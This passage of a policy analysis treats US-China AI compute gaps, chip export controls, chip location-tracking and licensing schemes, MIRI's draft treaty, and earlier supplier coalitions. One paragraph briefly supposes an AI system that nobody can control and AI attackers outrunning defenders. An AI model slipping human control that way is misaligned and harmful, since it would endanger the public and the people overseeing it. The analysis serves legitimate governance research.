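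| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x, the peak | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x, up from 6x | 17x | 5x |

In 2027 the size of the advantage depends mostly on American policy, because Chinese factories cannot expand much in a year. By 2030 it depends as much on Chinese production as on American policy. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production leaves the same 5x advantage as a transactional policy with slow growth. Chinese production has a larger effect under strict enforcement, because nearly all the chips Chinese developers can add are then domestic.

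These figures only partly support the critics' claim that controls are futile if China learns to make its own chips. Even with fast Chinese growth, strict enforcement leaves a gap of 5x, compared with 3x under the transactional policy. But the two policies might lead to different levels of Chinese production. If strict enforcement pushed Beijing from slow to fast growth and the transactional policy did not, the gap would be 5x under both.

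Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense without first closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental. Its transactional scenario is therefore less permissive than the situation before November. It thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts of influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing fully to either.

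The November rule on remote access has moved policy towards strict enforcement. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators there with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. But Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States. They also point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

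### Other forecasts

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access. That is close to Rhodium's figure for strict enforcement in 2027.

Before the November rule, the ServerNews report projected that the compute Chinese companies rent abroad would grow from one million H100-equivalents this year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This is the kind of growth enforcement has to prevent. The increase alone would exceed all the compute Chinese factories are expected to produce in 2026.

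Forecasts of chip production point to a much larger gap than Rhodium's. McGuire expects the best American chips to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by 2027, up from about five times. Anthropic cites an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's roadmaps that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's this year and 2% in 2027, measured in computing power. Total installed computing power will approach that ratio only slowly, because Chinese developers still have the foreign chips they bought earlier. These forecasts also stop in 2027, and Rhodium's outcomes differ mostly because of what Chinese factories do afterwards.

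The American side of the ratio is uncertain too. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2% of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie calls the American lead fragile because limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly restrict where companies can build. An electricity shortage in the United States would narrow the gap even if no extra chips reached China.

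### Winning a race and enforcing a ban

A large gap gives the coalition relative leverage, meaning it can do more with AI than the outsider can. But the coalition may still have no absolute leverage, which is the ability to keep the outsider below the amount of compute that a particular system requires.

Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind China because it has more compute. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because research does not divide neatly among more workers. An American company could therefore match China's pace with some of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched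 that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left over as China for running AI in the economy and the military.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also treated total compute as America's more important advantage. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, but by Epoch AI's measure they did not.

These arguments work well if the danger is that China gains economic or military superiority, but they are weaker if the danger is a system that nobody can control. Parrack suggests that the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, but that helps only if the defenders can contain the attackers. A ninefold size advantage over a reckless project outside the agreement would not make that project safe, and MIRI argues that a single such project could undo the restraint of every member.

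Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, but GPT-4 shows how quickly a coalition can lose absolute leverage. Training it took about 25,000 AI chips, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at least 80 times as much. A coalition can no longer deny China a model like GPT-4, and has leverage only over systems that need far more chips. CSIS reports expert estimates that a frontier training run could take millions of chips by 2030, which even a large national stock might not easily supply.

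### Falling compute requirements

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. At that rate, an outsider with one twelfth of the compute behind today's frontier models would reach today's frontier in

log 12 / log 3 ≈ 2.3 years

without adding a chip. The calculation assumes that the outsider learns the better methods as they appear.

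The same formula turns each of Rhodium's ratios into a delay, if the ratio between the two countries also holds between their leading projects.

| Compute gap | Requirement halves each year | Requirement falls threefold each year | Threefold, and the outsider doubles its compute each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 19 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 5x | 28 months | 18 months | 11 months |
| 7x | 34 months | 21 months | 13 months |
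| 12x | 43 months | 27 months | 17 months |
| 17x | 49 months | 31 months | 19 months |

A gap of 17x is nearly six times as large as a gap of 3x, but in the middle column it gives only 19 more months of delay. In the last column, an outsider that doubles its compute every year cuts the delay by almost 40%, so a coalition that cannot stop the algorithms from improving still has reason to stop new chips.

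China could shorten these times by pooling its chips, an objection Parrack also considers. Suppose the United States has 12 times China's compute and its largest developer controls a quarter of the American total. A single project with all of China's chips would have a third of that developer's compute and would reach the developer's present level in one year instead of 2.3. Pooling would leave China's other developers with no chips to train models or serve customers, but a government that saw the project as decisive might accept that.

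An outsider can also train for longer. If a frontier run takes three months, a developer with a twelfth of the chips would need three years to repeat it starting today. If the developer waited a year for the compute required to fall to a third, the run would take one year and finish two years from now. That is about six months sooner than if it waited until it could complete the run in three months.

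Algorithms might improve more slowly if the coalition held back. The threefold rate comes from a period when the best-equipped companies were looking for better methods at full speed, and many of those methods spread to their rivals. MIRI's proposed ban on research into better methods would also forbid citizens of member states from helping with it elsewhere. MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

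However, MIRI's answer depends heavily on China being part of the agreement. If China stayed out, it would have millions of chips and several companies able to use them for experiments, so its algorithms would keep improving, though probably more slowly than before. AI systems that do research could speed up that progress again.

A fixed limit on computation would also weaken quickly, because after four years at the threefold annual rate, a training run would need only one eighty-first of the original compute to produce the same capability. MIRI's draft lets the agreement's technical body lower its thresholds immediately when waiting would create a security risk, unless the governing council objects. As the thresholds fall, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters, which are easier to hide.

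### The argument over timing

Anthropic published its *2028* paper in May, four months before Amodei called for a slowdown. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and argues that the United States has limited time to secure its lead because AI plays a growing part in AI research. If Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, the paper says, it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". If Washington did nothing, Chinese developers could catch up with American ones or even overtake them. Anthropic also expects a large lead to make safety talks with China more productive.

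The lower end of that range is easier to defend than the upper end. If more chips and better algorithms together multiply what every developer can do by ten each year, as assumed earlier, an 11x gap is worth about 12 months. A 24-month lead would need a 100x gap, far above any of Rhodium's outcomes. A 7x gap would be worth ten months, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Distillation could explain the difference, as Anthropic believes. Stopping it might restore a few months of the lead, but most of the second year would have to come from AI research that compounds the leader's advantage.

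Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wants to keep selling chips to China, on the view that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In an April interview quoted in Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, he compared chips to telecommunications, where he said policy had driven American industry out of "basically the world". He said that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States.

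Chhabra draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In his account, Beijing used foreign technology to fill the gaps in its 5G industry until Chinese companies were strong enough to push out their competitors with subsidies. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party will not tolerate lasting dependence on anyone, because it wants other countries to depend on China. Beijing's restrictions on buying the H20 and H200 support his argument, since it is hard to keep a country dependent through sales when it turns away chips it is allowed to buy.

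Huang's position is also hard to reconcile with his claim that China is "right behind us". If China is that close, its dependence on Nvidia will soon end and cannot provide much leverage. Blablová and Rahman quote the claim in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. They agree that Chinese hardware has made real progress, but find that the country's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia and that major bottlenecks remain. If they are right, dependence could last longer, but refusing to sell could also have a longer effect.

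Chinese dependence on rented chips is the most useful kind for a coalition that may later want to slow China down, because the chips' owner can withdraw access. Rhodium's transactional scenario therefore somewhat understates Washington's leverage, since some of the compute it counts as Chinese could be cut off by the United States. The threat of a cutoff would still come too late if a Chinese developer had already trained the system the coalition feared.

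Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake. FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, calls the Chinese market "massively lucrative" for Huang in *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026). A strong Huawei would also compete with Nvidia outside China. Futurum argues that Huang is not defending Nvidia, because it is already the most profitable semiconductor company in history, but a profitable company can still want more customers. Anthropic buys chips instead of selling them, so it loses no chip sales to export controls, which hold back some of its competitors. It has given up some revenue for its position, though. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever in the world they were. These interests are a reason to give chip counts more weight than either company's account of how close China is, though they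 don't make either company's argument wrong.

Anthropic and MIRI both want governments to act soon, but for different reasons. Anthropic hopes that prompt action will produce a lead that sustains itself. MIRI warns that every year of delay makes an agreement harder to enforce, because better algorithms and hardware let smaller groups do dangerous work. It thinks governments should build a coalition while a dangerous project still needs a large, visible cluster. A longer American lead would not remove this problem, because the leader's own discoveries help shrink the cluster such a project needs.

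The choice of policy matters most if the critical period comes soon. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects it in 2027 and 2028, while SMIC is still trying to catch up. On Rhodium's figures, Washington could then decide whether the gap was about 7x or 12x, and Chinese factories could do little to change it. But a successful slowdown would delay the critical period. If the slowdown lasted into the 2030s, the coalition would still be relying on its advantage, but Chinese production could have cut the gap to 5x even under strict enforcement, and any given system would need far less compute than it does now.

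## Supplying chips with conditions attached

A coalition that supplies chips with conditions attached has some say in how outsiders use them, whereas refusing to sell gives it no say over the chips outsiders make or smuggle. The conditions range from the terms of an ordinary cloud contract to foreign inspectors in a data centre, but so far only the milder ones exist.

| Form | What the supplier learns | What it can stop | Hardware needed | Status in December 2026 |
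|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental from coalition cloud companies | Who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long | All use, at once | Nothing new | In wide commercial use |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Nothing directly, but the seller can refuse further orders | A secret key in each chip, plus software | Prototypes and a limited rollout |
| Renewable licences | Who asks for a renewal | All use, once the licence runs out | A counter and a key that the owner can't alter | Proposed |
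| Limits on linking chips | Almost nothing | Large training runs | Chips that recognise their permitted neighbours | Proposed |
| Inspected clusters | Whether chips train new models or run existing ones | Forbidden uses | None at first, tamper-resistant devices later | Proposed |

### Renting computing power

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can work out how large a model the customer could have trained, even without seeing the model. The November rule on remote access requires a licence above roughly 750 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its rated speed, that many chips would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and more than a century to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any frontier training run at a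 single site.

The rule applies to customers headquartered in any country under an American arms embargo, including China, according to Morrison Foerster. When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the purpose was to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around restrictions on shipping chips. A coalition that wanted restraint could use the same licences to approve a rental on condition that the customer kept its total computation under a limit or reported its large training runs.

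If Chinese companies rented compute from large American cloud providers, as in Rhodium's transactional scenario, the coalition would give up some of its compute advantage in return for this control. It would also have to rely on those providers, which earn money from these customers and might prefer not to question them.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification relies on the speed of light. The supplier runs a trusted server near the place where the chip is supposed to be. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server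 in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner.

Data takes detours on real networks, so the estimate is rough. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites former engineer Tim Fist as saying the method identifies the country a chip is in. It would work less well for a data centre near a border.

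The technology is fairly mature. Developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s (Dorsey 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*), and Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

Nvidia has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to use the tool if they are outside the United States. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

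Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone imported more than that, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million this year. The new requirement would have applied to Megaspeed but leaves out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if its owner rented it to Alibaba, so a coalition would also need rental controls.

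### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Like the MATCH Act, it is in the package of chip bills attached to the annual defence bill and is not yet law.

The committee's version gives the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, and lets the secretary choose the mechanism. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists three main options: regular audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and a signal to a trusted server. The act could therefore take full effect without any chip reporting its location.

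Audits would be the weakest choice. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act asks only for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. A signed reply from the chip would defeat the smugglers' trick of copying serial numbers onto other machines, because a copied label doesn't include the chip's secret key.

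The deadlines are long too. If the president signed the bill in late December and the committee's timetable survived, the first requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027. The secretary would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so those might not be required until the end of 2030, if the secretary chose to require them at all. The final text may differ. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered for the defence bill, would start an assessment on the day of enactment.

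The chip industry disputes that the technology is ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says it is impossible to prove that the system works at global scale before anyone deploys it, as trade associations want. Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use its own tool also weakens the association's case, though a tool run by cooperative customers has not been tested against a determined smuggler.

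BIS would have to act on the results, and its small budget already limits its enforcement. CBO estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would add work for ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. An agency that small benefits more from automatic reports than from having to arrange audits.

### Licences that run out and limits on linking

A smuggler can defeat a location check by keeping the chip offline. The supplier then knows that a chip is missing, but the chip still works. A renewable licence would solve this problem by making the chip stop working unless its owner obtained new permission.

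*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes "offline licensing" in its plan for a global pause button for AI training. Under this scheme, a licensing authority signs a licence file that allows one particular chip to do a certain amount of work. The chip checks the signature, tracks how much of the allowance is left, and stops or slows when it runs out. The owner can deliver the next licence by hand, so the chip never needs an internet connection.

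A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about a month at the rate assumed above. A developer would need a thousand such licences to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, so the authority could cap a country's total computation by rationing them. But the authority could not tell from the count whether the owner was training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting up, and he now intends to introduce one in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. The Chip Security Act does not go that far. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the Act prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process, and left performance throttling for later study.

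Limits on linking chips together would leave each chip running but make large clusters less useful. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while running a finished model takes far fewer. Al Ramiah and colleagues list a "fixed set" mechanism, under which a chip could exchange data at full speed only with a preset group, such as 64 chips. The buyer could run models for customers without telling the supplier anything about that work. But the limit would do little to stop an outsider from running thousands of AI researchers on separate groups of chips, and this gap matters more as AI takes over AI research.

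Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready to deploy, especially those that require hardware changes. Chip designers would probably have to build strong versions into a new generation of chips, so a slowdown in 2027 could not depend on those versions.

### What members would accept under MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unregistered. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would let anyone train a model with up to 10²² operations without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need approval and monitoring.

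At the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the first threshold and about five years to reach the second. A small unregistered cluster could therefore break the rule on approval fairly easily, but it could hardly complete a banned training run before somebody noticed. A hundred such clusters working together, however, could reach the second threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 18 days if the connections between them were perfect. Slow connections would make this take longer, but inspectors would still have to look for signs of such cooperation.

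The burden on members would be uneven. A company with 100,000 chips in one place could easily register the building, but a university department with three servers would have to move them or use somebody else's. The large company would mind the inspections more. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, to check whether they were being used to train new models or run existing ones. The draft lists the risk of leaking sensitive information among its drawbacks. MIRI wants to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which would allow more kinds of safe use with fewer inspections.

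Scher and colleagues also suggest encouraging other states to join by offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This would help with a problem O'Keefe left open, that a state could accept shared chips and then leave the coalition and keep them. If the coalition kept the chips on its own territory and gave members accounts, a departing state would lose its access and keep only its own models and data. A cluster on the departing state's territory would be much less secure, because the government could expel the inspectors and keep the machines.

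### Using the devices at home first

The devices that would check outsiders can also check coalition members. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on compute for capabilities research depends on auditors who know what American companies do with their chips. A register of chips, with signed reports of where they are, would tell the auditors how much compute each company has. Licences or inspections could then show how much of it goes to research. If the American government already ran such a system at home, it could ask Beijing to accept the same terms, and it would know from experience how often the devices fail or raise false alarms.

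The Chip Security Act would not produce that evidence, because its requirement covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. This limit also weakens enforcement, since a smuggler who buys chips inside the United States won't add a tracker before shipping them. Putting a tracker in every chip would help catch the smuggler and make American compliance visible. Rehman notes that the bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep records of where exported chips are and who uses them, and argues that a later treaty could use such records.

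China would still have little reason to believe reports that an American device sends to an American agency, so both sides would have to examine the design and check samples of the chips. The MIRI draft supports separate verification efforts by each country for this reason.

### Buyers' fears, old chips and tampering

Chinese companies have reason to distrust chips that Washington could switch off, and Huawei can promise never to disable its own. Allies may worry too, since the Commerce Department cut all foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June. Beijing was already holding down purchases of the H20 and H200, which have no such switch. If buyers refuse the conditions, China's chip industry grows faster, just as it would have if the coalition had refused to sell.

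Supporters answer that without verification, buyers face blanket restrictions, which are worse for them. The CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS must now choose between broad limits, which create demand for Chinese chips, and larger exports, which let more chips leak. Location checks would allow larger exports with less leakage. This argument is convincing for buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, but less so for buyers in China, because American law restricts exports to China itself. The rental market provides better evidence that Chinese buyers might accept conditions. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, although the owners can cut them off at any time. Their need for compute has outweighed that risk so far, but it may not once Huawei can supply more chips.

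Millions of existing chips have none of these features. Owners could install location software on some of them, since the prototypes run on H100s, but smugglers wouldn't install it. The share of chips without the features would fall much sooner inside the coalition than outside it. In the earlier example, 30 million of the 57 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of the year are new, so devices on every new chip would cover more than half of the American stock within a year. Most Chinese compute would remain outside the system for several years, and the coalition would still need other ways to monitor it.

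Whoever owns a chip can also attack it in private. Extracting a secret key from one chip would let a device in Singapore respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai. If each extraction took days of laboratory work, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would probably not bother, but one flaw in the shared software could expose them all. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require companies to report evidence of tampering, and CSIS says the draft required the commerce secretary to ensure the mechanisms created no exploitable weaknesses. These safeguards should be enough for location checks, where an error leads to an investigation. A licence that can shut down a data centre needs stronger safeguards, because an attacker who stole the licensing key could threaten hospitals and banks as well as AI developers.

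### Who holds the keys

The key's rightful holder would have the same power as a thief. If Washington alone could renew licences, it could coerce every country that bought the chips, and American companies too. Sharing control would reduce this danger. Suppose five members each held a key and any three could renew a licence. Two members could not keep a forbidden project running by themselves. They also could not shut down another country's chips, because the other three could still renew the licences.

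Sharing control over licences works badly with only two governments, and MIRI's draft begins with a council of just the United States and China. Requiring both signatures on every licence would let either government shut down the other's data centres, while requiring only one would let each license whatever it liked. Adding more governments would help, but China would probably object if most of them were American allies, and the United States would hesitate to let foreign governments decide whether its data centres could run.

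## Earlier supplier clubs: ozone, nuclear technology and Cold War trade

Suppliers of other dangerous goods have formed coalitions before. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began with 24 countries in 1987 and now includes every member of the United Nations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew from seven governments to 48, but several countries built nuclear weapons anyway. CoCom, the Western committee that controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, lasted more than 40 years and never tried to recruit the bloc's members.

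### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics. They destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and the damage is the same wherever anyone releases them. In 1987 the United States, Japan, much of Western Europe and a few developing countries agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. They later agreed to a near-total ban, with a deadline of the end of 1995 for rich countries.

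A limit on member countries alone would have encouraged CFC makers to move elsewhere, so the Montreal Protocol made members stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and, after an amendment, stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to refuse non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. They considered banning goods made with CFCs, such as electronics, but decided against it in 1993 because detecting the traces would have cost too much, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). A coalition that tried to ban services from AI models trained outside its limits would have similar trouble, since a model's answers don't show how much compute went into training it.

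The original text of the trade rules, UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, let members keep importing from a country that had not signed the treaty, as long as that country kept to the treaty's limits and reported its data.

South Korea shows how the pressure worked. Its factories made 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The OECD calls South Korea perhaps the most important example of the trade rules at work, but notes that it had other reasons to join, including technical help and a ten-year grace period for developing countries.

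Trade pressure was not enough to bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that countries able to make their own CFCs could have formed a separate trading bloc outside the treaty. In 1990 the rich members agreed to a fund that would cover poorer countries' extra compliance costs. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million for India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2007 contributors had paid in $2.27 billion, slightly less than Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China in one recent quarter.

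A drawback of the grace period was that consumption could keep growing. China's use of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994. In 1996 China asked the fund to pay for converting one halon plant while it was building others, according to DeSombre, and the fund's managers changed their rules to stop this. Any deal that paid a country to retire its AI chips would create the same incentive to build more of them first.

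Most substitutes for CFCs were not ready in 1987, although people often credit the treaty's success to cheap ones. DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, had stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed in 1986, when international regulation seemed likely. Many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs. DeSombre argues that companies developed the substitutes because the treaty guaranteed customers for them, and American taxes on CFCs then closed much of the price gap. Some users found they needed neither CFCs nor substitutes. Texas Instruments redesigned its production and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs.

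The main difference between CFCs and AI chips is the prospect of a substitute. A substitute for a dangerous AI system would have to be about as useful and also safe to control. A binding limit might speed up the search for one, as it did for CFCs. But in 1986 DuPont could say that alternatives to CFCs might be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives, and no AI company can give a similar estimate for solving the control problem.

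### The tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett thinks the trade ban was responsible for much of the ozone treaty's success, even though members never had to carry out the threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that outsiders believed the threat because a ban would also have helped the members, by keeping production from moving abroad. A threat to withhold chips is believable for a similar reason, because withholding them protects the coalition's lead, though the suppliers also lose sales.

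The threat also grows stronger as more countries join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show this in a model with identical countries. Members accept a costly limit and trade freely with one another. Outsiders avoid the cost and trade freely among themselves, and each group puts tariffs on the other. Suppose that M of the other countries are inside and O are outside. One more country gains by joining if

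g × (M − O) ≥ f,

where g is the value of open trade with one partner, and f is what the country saves by ignoring the limit.

A country that joins gains open trade with the M members and loses it with the O countries outside, so joining can't benefit it until more than half of the other countries are in. Beyond that tipping point, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. But if f is larger than g multiplied by the number of other countries, joining never benefits a country.

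Barrett and Dannenberg tested the model on groups of five students in Germany, who played for money. In one version f was 3 and g was 1, so a player gained by joining only if the other four joined too. When any single player could trigger the link between trade and the limit, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. When the link needed four votes and its supporters had to accept the limit, three quarters of the groups adopted it and succeeded. A treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have signed works in the same way, because no country is bound until then.

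There is some evidence that participation in the Montreal Protocol reached a tipping point. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used countries' ratification dates to estimate how governments influenced one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's summary, early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt the treaty because of the trade restriction.

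The middle-power plan's threshold is 20% of the world's GDP and population, well short of half. In the model, a club of that size would be too small to grow through trade pressure alone. But the model treats all countries as equal, and trade with Taiwan and South Korea matters much more to a buyer of AI chips than trade with most other countries. Malaysia's data centres depend almost entirely on chips from the coalition, so if those suppliers belonged, Malaysia would be past the tipping point from the first day.

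China is a harder case because the more chips its own factories make, the less it loses by staying out. If Beijing also believed that advanced AI would decide which country was strongest, its gain from staying out, f, could be larger than any loss of trade.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor. Two months earlier, the US National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974) had proposed talks with other suppliers because the existing committee was too narrow and did not include France.

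Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* notes that they came from both sides of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in almost everything else, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

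Elliott and Lodal told Secretary of State Kissinger in *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal* that the seven generally agreed on a basic condition of sale: a buyer should have to promise not to use the exports to make a nuclear explosive. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

The group could build on a wider bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Five other members keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

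The suppliers were slow to agree on stricter terms. In 1976 Britain proposed that they sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities, including activities unrelated to the exports. Most delegations supported the idea and only France opposed it, according to a British report in NonPro Archive's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023). The group did not adopt the rule until 1992, after inspectors found a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

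Membership grew anyway. The group now has 48 governments, more than any other export-control arrangement, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Existing members must agree unanimously to invite a new one, which must accept the guidelines in full. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates this procedure to 1993. China, a member since 2004, has used its vote to keep India out.

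Pakistan built nuclear weapons despite the suppliers' controls. The suppliers closed one route in 1978, when France, under American pressure, backed out of a contract for a plant that could have separated plutonium. But the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands, and Pakistani agents bought the parts from European companies, often one component at a time. Many of those parts were not on any control list. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The controls had probably delayed it by several years, but they couldn't stop a government that was willing to make almost any sacrifice. Khan's network, which grew out of Pakistan's programme, also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

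Nuclear inspectors look for a few rare materials that most businesses never handle, but ordinary data centres hold millions of AI chips. O'Keefe, who draws loosely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, warns that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop and that AI will need new ones.

### CoCom

The United States and six Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. By 1953 it included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Any exception needed every member's consent, but CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists itself.

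CoCom denied technology to the Soviet Union without setting limits that both sides had to follow. Its members could build whatever they liked with the restricted goods, and the Soviet Union could not obtain those goods by accepting inspections or giving up a weapon.

CoCom's members often disagreed about how much trade to give up. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter list that applied to China. During the 1970s the United States, which had pushed hardest for the controls, became the heaviest user of exceptions. The worst quarrel came in 1982, over equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline that CoCom had not banned. The Reagan administration tried to stop European companies that used American technology from supplying it. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Washington gave way within five months. The Netherlands is now contesting a similar American legal claim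 over ASML.

CoCom's enforcement depended on companies describing their exports truthfully. In 1983 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, delivered milling machines to the Soviet Union that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The export papers described a simpler machine that CoCom allowed. Member governments learned of the sale only after an employee of a trading company involved in it wrote to CoCom in 1985. The US Congress punished both companies, and Japan and Norway tightened their export controls. The damage is hard to measure because some quieter Soviet submarines had entered service before the machines arrived.

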